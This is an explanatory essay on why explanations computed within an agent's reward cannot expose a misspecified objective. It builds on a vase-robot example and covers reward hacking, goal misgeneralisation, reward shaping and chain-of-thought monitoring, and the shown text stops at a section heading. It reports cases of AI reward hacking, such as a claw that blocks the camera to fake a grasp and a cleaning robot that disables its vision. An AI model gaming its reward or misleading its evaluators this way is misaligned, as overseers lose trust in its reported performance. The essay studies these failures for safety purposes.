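# Why explanations computed within an agent's objective cannot expose a misspecified objective

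## Objectives, rewards and explanations

Many AI systems learn to act by trial and error, guided by a score that their designers choose. People who rely on such a system often want to know why it took one action and not another, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning develops methods for answering them. A natural answer is that the chosen action scored better under the system's objective. That answer is harder to use when the objective doesn't match what the designer wanted.

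### How a reward becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning involves an agent, which is the program that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything those actions affect. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (where a robot stands in a room, say), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Training is a search for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the quantity to maximise as

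$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Many designers also multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

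That sum describes a whole course of behaviour, but an agent has to choose one action at a time. Q-values relate the sum to individual actions. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. An action with a negative immediate reward can still have a high Q-value if it leads to large enough rewards later. Once an agent has the Q-values of the best policy, it only needs to take the action with the highest one in each state.

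The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, build on a standard method, Q-learning, that works as follows. The agent keeps a running estimate for each pair of state and action. It mostly picks the action that looks best so far, and now and then it picks at random. After each action it sees a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and it moves its old estimate a little way towards

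$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward it just received plus the best it currently expects from there on. If it tries every action in every state often enough, and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate, the estimates settle on the true Q-values. Other methods adjust the policy directly and make actions that led to high reward more probable. Either way the training works on $r$. If the designer cares about something that never changes $r$, every update comes out exactly as it would have if the designer did not care.

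Developers also train language models this way. The actions are pieces of text, and the reward may come from an automatic check of the final answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings.

### A robot, a vase and two routes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose reward covers only moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper argues that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest.

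A robot has to cross a room. It earns 10 for reaching the goal on the far side and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses a carpet, for which the designer subtracts 0.5 to account for wear. The robot also breaks a vase that stands on this route. The long route takes 6 steps and avoids both the carpet and the vase. The robot chooses its route once, at the door. Outcomes are deterministic and rewards are not discounted, so the Q-value of each choice is the sum of the rewards that follow.

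| Route | Goal | Steps | Carpet | Total under the stated reward | Designer's charge for the vase | Total with that charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −4 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −20 | −14.5 |
| Long | 10 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The short route has a Q-value of 5.5 and the alternative has 4, so a robot that has learned these values correctly takes the short route. The fault is in the reward, because the designer remembered the carpet but forgot the vase. If asked, the designer would have added a penalty of 20 for the vase, which would leave the short route 18.5 behind. Any penalty above 1.5, the current gap between the routes, would be enough to reverse their order.

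In one of the simulated grid-world rooms in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an agent that followed only the specified reward walked over a vase on the way to its goal. Two other agents, whose rewards included a penalty for side effects, avoided it.

### Three things called the objective

"The robot's objective" could mean three things here. The intended objective, $R^*$, is what the designer or user wants the agent to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The stated reward, $R$, is the function or grading procedure that scores the agent in training. The learned goal is what the trained agent actually pursues.

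In the example, $R^*$ is $R$ with a penalty for breaking the vase, set at 20 for convenience. Outside the laboratory, designers usually have no such second function, and most could not say whether the penalty should be 20 or 12 before a vase was broken. Experimenters can write both functions because they build the whole environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, keeps the agent's reward separate from a performance function that reflects the behaviour the experimenters want. In one environment, the performance function subtracts 5 from the reward if the agent leaves a box against a wall, and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner.

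Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the economics of contracts to argue that the gap between $R$ and $R^*$ is mostly not due to carelessness. People who write contracts cannot foresee every circumstance, working out the clauses takes effort, and some matters are impossible to describe or verify. Reward designers face much the same limits, and nobody yet knows how to make an agent learn from certain rewards at all. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also ask what would happen if the designer hired a person to carry the boxes, under a contract that pays per box and mentions no vases. The person would walk round the vase because, unlike the robot's reward, the contract has implied terms that come from law and custom, and the person knows roughly what they are.

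### How the three come apart

A misspecified objective is a stated reward whose pursuit leads to behaviour that violates the intended objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats a reward as misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. One can also define misspecification by what the designer expected the agent to do. Because the first definition depends on behaviour, a misspecification may not be detectable during training. In the version of the vase example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, the robot trains in a room without obstacles and the vase appears only after deployment. $R$ and $R^*$ agree about every route in the training room, so watching the robot there would never reveal that $R$ omits the vase.

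Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated reward while failing the intended objective. Ngo and colleagues recount a case in which the stated reward was human approval rather than a formula. People watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the people approved.

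Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" only for clever solutions that satisfy the letter of an objective but pervert its spirit, such as a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. They classed the vase example as a "negative side effect". Later formal definitions drop this distinction. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) compares a proxy reward with the true one and calls the proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The vase robot's reward fails this test because switching from the long route to the short one raises the stated total by 1.5 and lowers the intended total by 18.5. Almost every reward fails if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random with fixed probabilities, because a pair of rewards can then pass only when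 one of them is constant.

That makes hackability in this sense so common that it is not much use for deciding whether something has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking when it earns less true reward than the base policy. If people ordinarily take the long route across the room, the base policy earns 4 and the robot's earns −14.5, so the robot is reward hacking.

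An agent can also learn the wrong objective when the reward is right. Suppose the designer adds the charge of 20, so that $R$ now matches $R^*$, but in every training room the goal happens to stand under a window. A policy that heads for the goal and a policy that heads for the window, both avoiding vases, then earn identical scores. If the goal is moved to another wall, the two policies head for different places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces this kind of failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, to the fact that many different policies can do equally well in training. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on accidents such as the network's random starting values. The term applies only when the agent acts competently, as though it had acquired a new goal. It covers a robot that walks smoothly to the window, or an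 agent in the paper's experiments that kept following a partner that led it into penalties, but not a robot that gets stuck in a corner.

Shah and colleagues count as a goal anything the agent's behaviour is consistent with pursuing well, whether or not the network represents it. Ngo and colleagues say a policy has "internally-represented goals" only if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. A learned goal in the weaker sense summarises the agent's behaviour, while one in the stronger sense is part of the mechanism that produces it, so a person with the right tools might find it there.

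Real cases are harder to sort than these definitions suggest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when the reward is imperfect and the agent also generalises badly from it. A forum post, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, discusses a hide-and-seek game in which one team exploited a glitch to throw away a ramp that its opponents needed. The simulation's faulty physics seems at least as responsible for that as the reward, which people usually blame. The vase robot is a clean case because its learned goal matches its stated reward exactly, and the only error is the mismatch between that reward and what the designer wanted.

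### Explaining an action

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had expected, so the right answer depends on the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor explanation of why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

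The review also separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The two are easy to confuse in the robot's case. If someone asks why it took the short route, a correct reply is that the short route is worth 5.5 and the long one 4. This describes how the robot chose. It also sounds like a justification, but it justifies the choice only to someone who already accepts the scoring.

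The reply is at least faithful, meaning that it describes what really produced the action, which not every explanation does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns against after-the-fact rationalisations that sound plausible but are not valid, since they can raise a user's trust without any basis in how the agent decides. The survey covers many forms of explanation, including images that highlight which part of a scene affected a decision and methods that identify influential training experiences. The forms that matter most for a wrong objective are contrastive explanations, value-based explanations and chains of thought.

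A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" The rejected alternative is called the foil, which for the vase robot is the long route. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that simulates both courses of action and reports how their expected consequences differ. In its example, an agent crosses a small grid containing a forest, traps and a monster, and a user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up.

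Value-based explanations show the user the numbers an agent used to choose an action. Juozapaitis and colleagues use reward decomposition, which splits the reward and each Q-value into the same named parts so that a user can compare two actions part by part. For the robot, these parts are the goal, the steps and the carpet. Milani and colleagues say that such explanations give information "in terms of the agent's objectives".

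A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. According to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, this training mostly does not score the reasoning itself, but shapes it indirectly by rewarding the final answers it helps produce. The reasoning can therefore contain things that would be penalized in the model's outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. But it is an incomplete record, because some of the computation never appears in words.

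Contrastive and value-based explanations, in their usual form, are explanations within the objective. They explain an action using the agent's objective, its model of the world and its policy, and no other standard of success. A chain of thought may or may not be an explanation within the objective, because a language model's training text contains a lot about vases and their owners, and some of that can appear in the reasoning even if the reward has no term for it.

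An explanation computed within an agent's objective takes that objective as given, so it is the same whether or not the objective is what the designer wanted. Discovering that the objective is wrong requires outside evidence, meaning information about the intended objective that did not enter the explanation through the stated reward. The thesis will turn out to be too strong if it means that such explanations can never help anyone discover a wrong objective.

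## Why an explanation that takes the objective as given is no evidence for it

A designer who really does not care about vases would write the same reward for the vase robot, train the same robot and hear the same explanation as the designer who forgot the vase. So the explanation cannot help anyone work out which of the two designers built the robot. The formal argument makes the same point using probabilities.

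### The argument in symbols

Write $E$ for the explanation. Three things go into it: the stated reward $R$, the agent's model of the world, and its policy. The policy came out of training, and training used no standard of success except $R$. The intended objective $R^*$ influenced all this only once, when the designer had it in mind while writing $R$. The order of influence is therefore

$$R^*\rightarrow R\rightarrow E$$

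with the layout of the room and the accidents of training coming in from the side. Once $R$ is fixed, the probability of getting any particular explanation no longer depends on $R^*$:

$$P(E\mid R,R^*)=P(E\mid R)$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Take a person who already knows $R$ and has some belief $P(R^*\mid R)$ about what the designer wants. Bayes' rule gives that person's belief after hearing the explanation:

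$$P(R^*\mid R,E)=\frac{P(E\mid R,R^*)\,P(R^*\mid R)}{P(E\mid R)}=P(R^*\mid R)$$

The two probabilities of $E$ cancel, so the belief does not change. This holds however long, clear or accurate the explanation is, and even if it is perfectly faithful. A faithful account of the vase robot describes only what produced the action, and $R^*$ played no part in that after the designer finished writing $R$.

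The argument barely changes if the agent has learned a goal that differs from $R$. Suppose training produced a robot that heads for windows. A faithful explanation would then give the value of getting to the window, and someone who knows $R$ would see that training had gone wrong. They still could not tell from the explanation whether $R$ was the right objective to train on.

### A 20% doubt about the vase

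A colleague of the designer has read the reward, which lists amounts for the goal, the steps and the carpet. The colleague has seen a few such lists and thinks there is a 20% chance that this one omits something important to the designer. The colleague asks the robot why it took the short route, and the robot answers that the short route is worth 5.5 and the long one 4.

If the list omits something important, the robot was certain to give this answer. If the list is complete, the robot was also certain to give it. The colleague's new belief is

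$$\frac{0.2\times 1}{0.2\times 1+0.8\times 1}=0.2$$

If the robot garbled half its answers, each 1 would become 0.5, and the result would still be 0.2. Asking about a hundred more routes would not change the result either, because every answer follows from a list that the colleague has already read.

Suppose instead that we ask the resident of the house to watch the robot, and that they object nine times in ten if the reward omits something important and one time in ten if it doesn't.

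| What the colleague observes | Probability if the reward omits something important | Probability if it does not | Belief afterwards that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's explanation | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| The same explanation from a robot that garbles half its answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The resident objects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| The resident watches and does not object | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3% |

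The numbers for the resident are invented, but any two unequal numbers would change the belief. Even the resident's silence is good evidence that the reward is complete, while the robot's explanation is no evidence of that.

The explanation is evidence only about how well the robot pursues the reward it has. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, gives an example. An agent moves about a small grid that contains pits, and the instructor edits the reward for falling into one. The agent heads for a pit whether the reward is +5 or +20, but this is the best policy only when the reward is above about 7.8. So at +5 the agent is poorly trained and has settled for a convenient shortcut, while at +20 it is following the best policy for its reward. The behaviour looks the same, and only a comparison with the correctly computed values separates the two cases.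 *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the tool's makers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

An explanation that compares Q-values could help with that diagnosis by showing whether the agent's estimates are right. But the diagnosis starts from the fact that the instructor does not want the agent in the pit, which is not contained in any Q-value.

The colleague could also learn something about the room. Suppose the explanation describes the consequences of each route, including a broken vase, and the colleague hadn't known there was a vase. The colleague already assumed that people don't want their vases broken, so their belief about what the designer wants does not change. But they now think the robot is more likely to do damage in this house, because they have learned that the omission matters here. They would not learn this from an explanation that lists only the goal, the steps and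 the carpet, because it doesn't mention the vase.

### Viewers who do not know the reward

The argument applies to someone who already knows $R$. Most people who deal with an AI system do not.

The vase's owner knows that breaking it would be bad but has never seen the reward, and thinks it 80% likely that the designer included a penalty for breakages. The robot then gives a full breakdown of the short route's value into goal, steps and carpet. It includes no penalty for the vase, so the owner goes from a 20% suspicion that the reward is wrong to near certainty. The colleague could hear the same breakdown and stay at 20%. They differ because the owner learned $R$ from the explanation and compared it with an $R^*$ the owner already had.

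Even a stranger who knows neither $R$ nor $R^*$ can learn a little about $R^*$ this way, because a reward is some evidence of what its designer wanted. Someone who hears that the robot loses half a point for crossing the carpet will guess that the designer cares about carpets. There is a ceiling on this. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that when $R^*$ influences $E$ only through $R$,

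$$I(R^*;E)\le I(R^*;R)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells an ideal reasoner about another. The explanation can pass on what the reward already reveals about the designer's wishes, and no more.

An ideal reasoner has unlimited time to compute, though, and designers don't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object to the inequality on this ground. Their example is an encrypted message. In the standard theory the encrypted text carries just as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. Anyone who actually has to read the message is better off with the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer can use. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the improvement in the observer's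 best prediction of $Y$ when the observer gets to see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\rightarrow Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the smallest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that the methods in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. Under this definition, computation can create information, and decrypting the message does so.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game alone. The rules are short and the learning algorithm is simple to describe, so the classical theory implies that the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

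A designer is in much the same position with a reward function. The designer wrote $R$ but may never have worked out what it implies in a room with a vase in it. An explanation is computed from $R$, and it can show the designer an unforeseen consequence, such as that the short route, which passes the table with the vase on it, scores 1.5 higher. The designer may then see that this is not what they wanted. This is a real exception to the thesis, and probably a common one, since rewards for serious systems are much longer than three lines. The explanation doesn't need to contain anything about $R^*$, because the designer judges the consequence by their own standard. How often that happens depends on what the explanation shows the reader, and "5.5 against 4" does little to prompt such a judgment.

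### Models that know more than their reward

The other premise is that $R^*$ affects $E$ only through $R$. This is true by construction for the vase robot, but it's doubtful for a language model, because the model has also learned from human writing what people want.

Suppose a language model plans the robot's route, and before choosing it writes that the owner would probably be unhappy about the vase. If the model writes this 60% of the time when the reward omits something important and 10% of the time when it doesn't, reading it should raise the colleague's probability of an omission from 20% to 60%. If the model doesn't write this, the colleague should lower that probability to 10%. The note is outside evidence, even though it appears in the agent's own reasoning.

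Whether such notes survive training is an empirical question. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the reward. Each task has a written intent, a true reward that implements it and a misspecified reward that favours behaviour departing from it. The experimenters train one model on each reward and compare the models' reasoning. They count an output as reward hacking if the misspecified reward scores it higher than the true one does. The reasoning of the model trained on the misspecified reward is harder to monitor. This weakens the case for relying on this exception, because it suggests that human text informs the written reasoning less well in just the cases where it would be useful.

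The explanation method can also provide a second route. Suppose the programmer of the explanation module thinks people generally want to hear about breakages, and makes the module report every broken object whether or not breakages affect the reward. The robot still optimises only $R$, but $E$ now depends on the programmer's idea of what matters. If that idea is related to $R^*$, the equation $P(E\mid R,R^*)=P(E\mid R)$ fails, so by the definition used here $E$ is no longer an explanation within the objective.

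### Rewards that explanations cannot tell apart

The vase owner found the fault by learning $R$ from a complete breakdown of it. Most explanations report only values or differences between values. How much of $R$ could someone recover from those?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats Q-values, policies and observed behaviour each as a function of the reward, and groups together all the rewards that give the same output. No amount of that output is enough to tell the rewards in a group apart, and anything computed from it is at least as ambiguous. An explanation built from Q-values therefore cannot distinguish between two rewards that have the same Q-values.

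Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, but this can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle does better by going round in circles for ever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. Their simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away from it, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

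The cure is to charge for going backwards exactly what the designer pays for going forwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and make the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the change in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to the Q-values, start from the equation that the best Q-values satisfy,

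$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing:

$$Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the new reward $R'$. So the quantity $Q-\Phi$ satisfies the equation that defines the best Q-values under $R'$, and since that equation has only one solution,

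$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The shift depends on the state and not on the action. If the agent compares two actions in the same state, the shift cancels.

Suppose the vase robot's designer adds a progress bonus of this kind that comes to 6 on any path from the door to the goal. The short route is now worth 11.5 and the long one 10. The gap is still 1.5, so the robot makes the same choice and a contrastive explanation gives the same advantage. A user who hears only the contrast can't tell whether the designer shaped the reward. The user doesn't need to know, because the result holds for any room and any way the world responds to actions, so the robot would behave the same everywhere with or without the bonus. Shaping therefore doesn't spoil a good reward or fix one that leaves out the vase.

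Other ambiguities do cause harm. Suppose two robots work in a building with no cats, and their rewards are identical except that one subtracts 20 for running into a cat. Every route through the building has the same value under both rewards, and both robots give the same explanations there. If they move to a house with a cat, the robot with the penalty goes round it and the other may not.

Skalse and colleagues show that even if a policy tries every action at least occasionally, observing it forever leaves the reward undetermined for anything the agent cannot reach. A policy that always takes the best action may also skip many places it could have reached. The reward in those places can vary a great deal, as long as it isn't high enough to make a detour worthwhile. Asking about a foil helps because the answer also covers places along the rejected route, but the user learns nothing about routes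 they don't ask about.

Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one setting can lead to different behavior in another, even without new places or objects. Suppose the short route passes close enough to the vase to knock it down one time in ten. One reward subtracts 2 whenever the vase falls, and another subtracts 0.2 for every pass, whether or not it falls. The average penalty is 0.2 under both, so the short route is worth 5.3 and the robot takes it. If the hallway is then narrowed so that the vase falls nine times in ten, the average penalty under the first reward rises to 1.8. The short route is then worth only 3.7, and the robot switches to the long route, which is worth 4. Under the second reward the short route is still worth 5.3, so the robot keeps taking it and usually knocks down the vase.

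Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two rewards can have identical Q-values in the training environment and still differ by any amount wherever a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. The proof needs rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome, as the penalty for a fallen vase does. A user who sees only expected values can't spot the difference, though reading the rule behind each penalty would reveal it. Data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, which is a reason to ask a robot for explanations in more than one house.

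### Behaviour does not settle what an agent wants

So far we have assumed that the comparison standard, $R^*$, is in the mind of the designer or the vase's owner. An obvious way to learn it without asking is to watch what people do. People walk round vases, so a machine that observes them should be able to conclude that vases matter.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this conclusion needs an assumption that no amount of observation can supply. People do not always act in their own interest, so their behaviour depends on both a reward $R$, which is what they want, and a planner $p$, the more or less rational process that turns wants into actions. Together these produce a policy, $p(R)=\pi$, and an observer sees only $\pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward,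 because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy.

A person who walks round the vase may value it and plan well, may want nothing and be walking purely out of habit, or may want the vase broken and choose the worst possible means to that end at every step. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in this room and every other room, so collecting data from more environments, which helped with the robot, does not help to tell them apart.

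Most people respond that the first story is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair of planner and reward. The absurd pairs score as very simple on this measure. Adding a few instructions to a program for the policy turns it into "wants nothing, does this anyway", whereas a realistic account of human wants and biases is long. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost no length, so "wants the vase broken and always fails" is about as simple as the sensible story. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one can always design a language to favour the right answer. But nobody has a natural programming language in which the problem goes away, and an agent that acted on a wrong pair could do enormous damage while judging itself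 helpful.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* connects this to ordinary scientific practice. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, as with the colleague's 20%. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters a lot with preferences, because a machine that is supposed to help has to act on one theory or the other.

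This ambiguity is milder for the robot itself, because engineers know the algorithm that trained it and so have a fair idea of its planner. For people, researchers usually assume a simple planner, such as one that mostly picks the best option but makes random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such assumptions are always somewhat false. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite plenty of psychological evidence against both. Experiments cited in the paper show that a wrong assumption of this sort can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

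Yet people successfully guess each other's wishes every day, and often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. Outside evidence about $R^*$ has to include some of these assumptions. An agent that treats its stated reward as uncertain and looks for evidence of the real one also needs them to interpret that evidence.

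### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, which says that no conclusion about what ought to be follows purely from facts about what is. Similarly, an explanation of how the robot maximises $R$ gives only facts about the robot, and adding more detail doesn't support the further claim that it ought to maximise $R$.

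Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act, whether it was a good one or not, while a normative reason actually counts in favour of the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this distinction to argue that the demand for explainable AI is often a demand for the wrong thing. They hold that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a system.

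They argue that trust does not require an explanation, citing paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that run them. They also describe how American appeals judges review a verdict by checking the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors, without trying to find out what really motivated the judge. If the reasons are sound, the verdict can stand.

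They argue that transparency is not sufficient for trust by imagining a simple and completely transparent algorithm that manages a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the proper factors correctly, but it also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understands this algorithm will trust it less.

In the sports car example, the patients discover that the algorithm is bad because somebody explained it to them. They learned $R$ from the explanation, and they already knew that the colour of a car has nothing to do with who should get a kidney. So the example shows that transparency does not make a system good, but also that it can help people find out that a system is bad.

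The appeals court analogy is weaker for agents. Judges can assess a verdict on its merits without considering motives because it is a single decision, but an agent goes on to act in places where nobody has checked it. A robot penalized for each pass and a robot penalized for each fallen vase make the same choice in the wide hallway, so an appeal judge would treat them alike. Only their objectives predict what they'll do in the narrow hallway. Babic and colleagues hold that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if no one can explain it. This seems right for a system that keeps doing the job on which people tested it, but is much less clear for one that goes on to do something else.

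European law emphasizes explanation far more than justification. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define a justification as reasons meant to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects, and look for both concepts in two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, but contains no explicit duty to justify them. The AI Act requires transparency and uses the language of accountability, but does not use the word "justification" or define "explanation".

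One of their examples shows the kind of explanation a person can get under such rules. A bank's model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default. The applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. SHAP, a widely used technique, breaks the estimate into a base of 0.4, plus 0.2 for the low income, plus 0.3 for the defaults, minus 0.1 for the job. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. This is a good explanation of the refusal, but it takes for granted that the risk of default should decide who gets a loan and that the bank has put the cut-off in the right place. The applicant would get the same four numbers even if the bank's policy were indefensible.

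The gap is wider when the measure stands in for something else. One healthcare system used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra resources, with expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The algorithm was fully transparent, so anyone could see how it calculated expected spending. But this did not show whether spending tracks need, or whether need is the right criterion.

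One proposal is to have a second model, trained on moral philosophy and the relevant professional knowledge, write an argument that the first model's decision is correct. The argument need not describe how the first model reached the decision. In the formal argument, this opens another route from $R^*$ to $E$, so it could be evidence. But because the second model argues for every decision, good or bad, the existence of an argument is not evidence. Only its quality can be, and the reader has to be able to judge that. The proposal's proponents accept that readers are often poor judges of plausible reasoning. They reply that people are even worse at coming up with sound justifications unaided, and that a bad argument at least contains errors the reader might catch.

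### Publishing the goal and the measure

If the problem is that an explanation contains $R$ but not $R^*$, one remedy is to publish both. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose roughly this in *Transparency as design publicity*. A system's operator would publish the goal the system serves and why it is valuable, how the designers translated that goal into something a computer can measure, how well the system performs on that measure, and proof that the operator applies the same rules to everyone.

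A misspecified objective would show up in the translation from a goal to a measurable target. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is about to lose. It could count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year with neither revenue nor flights. Only the first definition would count someone who flew that year solely on free promotional tickets as lost. An explanation of why the model flagged a particular customer would use whichever definition the designers had picked, without showing that there was an alternative.

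Their longer example is a stadium that installs face recognition to keep out terrorists. The published goal is to prevent an attack without too much disruption or unfairness. The published translation of that goal is to maximise the share of correct classifications, which treats letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent fan. It also defines fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups. Because this is all written out, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, and ethicists can object to that definition of fairness. They could not base either objection on an explanation of why the gate stopped one particular person.

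Publishing the goal has a limit, because the designer writes both the goal and the reward. A designer who forgot the vase would presumably publish something like "carry boxes across the room quickly, without wearing out the carpet". That statement would match the reward perfectly, and both would be wrong. But publication also lets other people read the goal. Loi and colleagues don't expect operators to offer a complete or final justification, only to commit themselves in public so that others can argue with them. A reader who owns a vase may notice that the goal doesn't mention it. This is much closer to asking the resident than to asking the robot, and how well it works depends on the range of people who read the statement.

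### Contesting a decision

People who have lost a loan or a job because of an algorithm still want to know why, and with good reason, since an explanation helps them fight the decision.

An explanation that takes the objective as given can still be useful. A loan applicant who sees that two recent defaults added 0.3 to the estimate may know that one of them belongs to someone else with the same name. Loi and colleagues, who are critical of explanations for individual decisions, accept that some give people a practical way to get a better result next time by naming a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as a higher income. In both cases the applicant accepts the bank's criterion and either corrects the bank's facts or tries to meet the criterion, without asking whether it is a good one.

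Sometimes a person contests the criterion itself, as the patients in the organ queue would. The explanation then does for them what it did for the owner of the vase, and it may be the only way for someone outside the organisation to learn anything about $R$. But it has to describe $R$ correctly, and Babic and colleagues doubt that the popular methods do. LIME, one of the best known, fits a straight-line model to the system's behaviour near a single case. The weights it reports can differ from one rejected applicant to the next, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point is wrong about the curve elsewhere. An applicant who challenges the bank over those weights may be challenging a rule that the bank doesn't use.

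Some faults do not show up in any single case. If a lender's model uses postcodes, and postcodes in that city largely follow race, each rejected applicant may learn that their postcode counted against them, but none of the explanations will mention race. Loi and colleagues note that the opposite mistake is also possible. An explanation may show that a different race would have changed the decision, which looks discriminatory, when the designers had included race to even out the model's errors between groups. To tell these situations apart, someone has to compare the decisions about many applicants by race.

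## What contrastive and value-based explanations compute

"5.5 against 4" is about the least informative explanation the vase robot could give. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several methods that give a user more information, and most newer methods extend them. They all explain why the robot takes the short route instead of the long one. Applying each method to the vase robot shows at which step the vase disappears from the explanation, and in which cases it remains.

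### Simulating both routes

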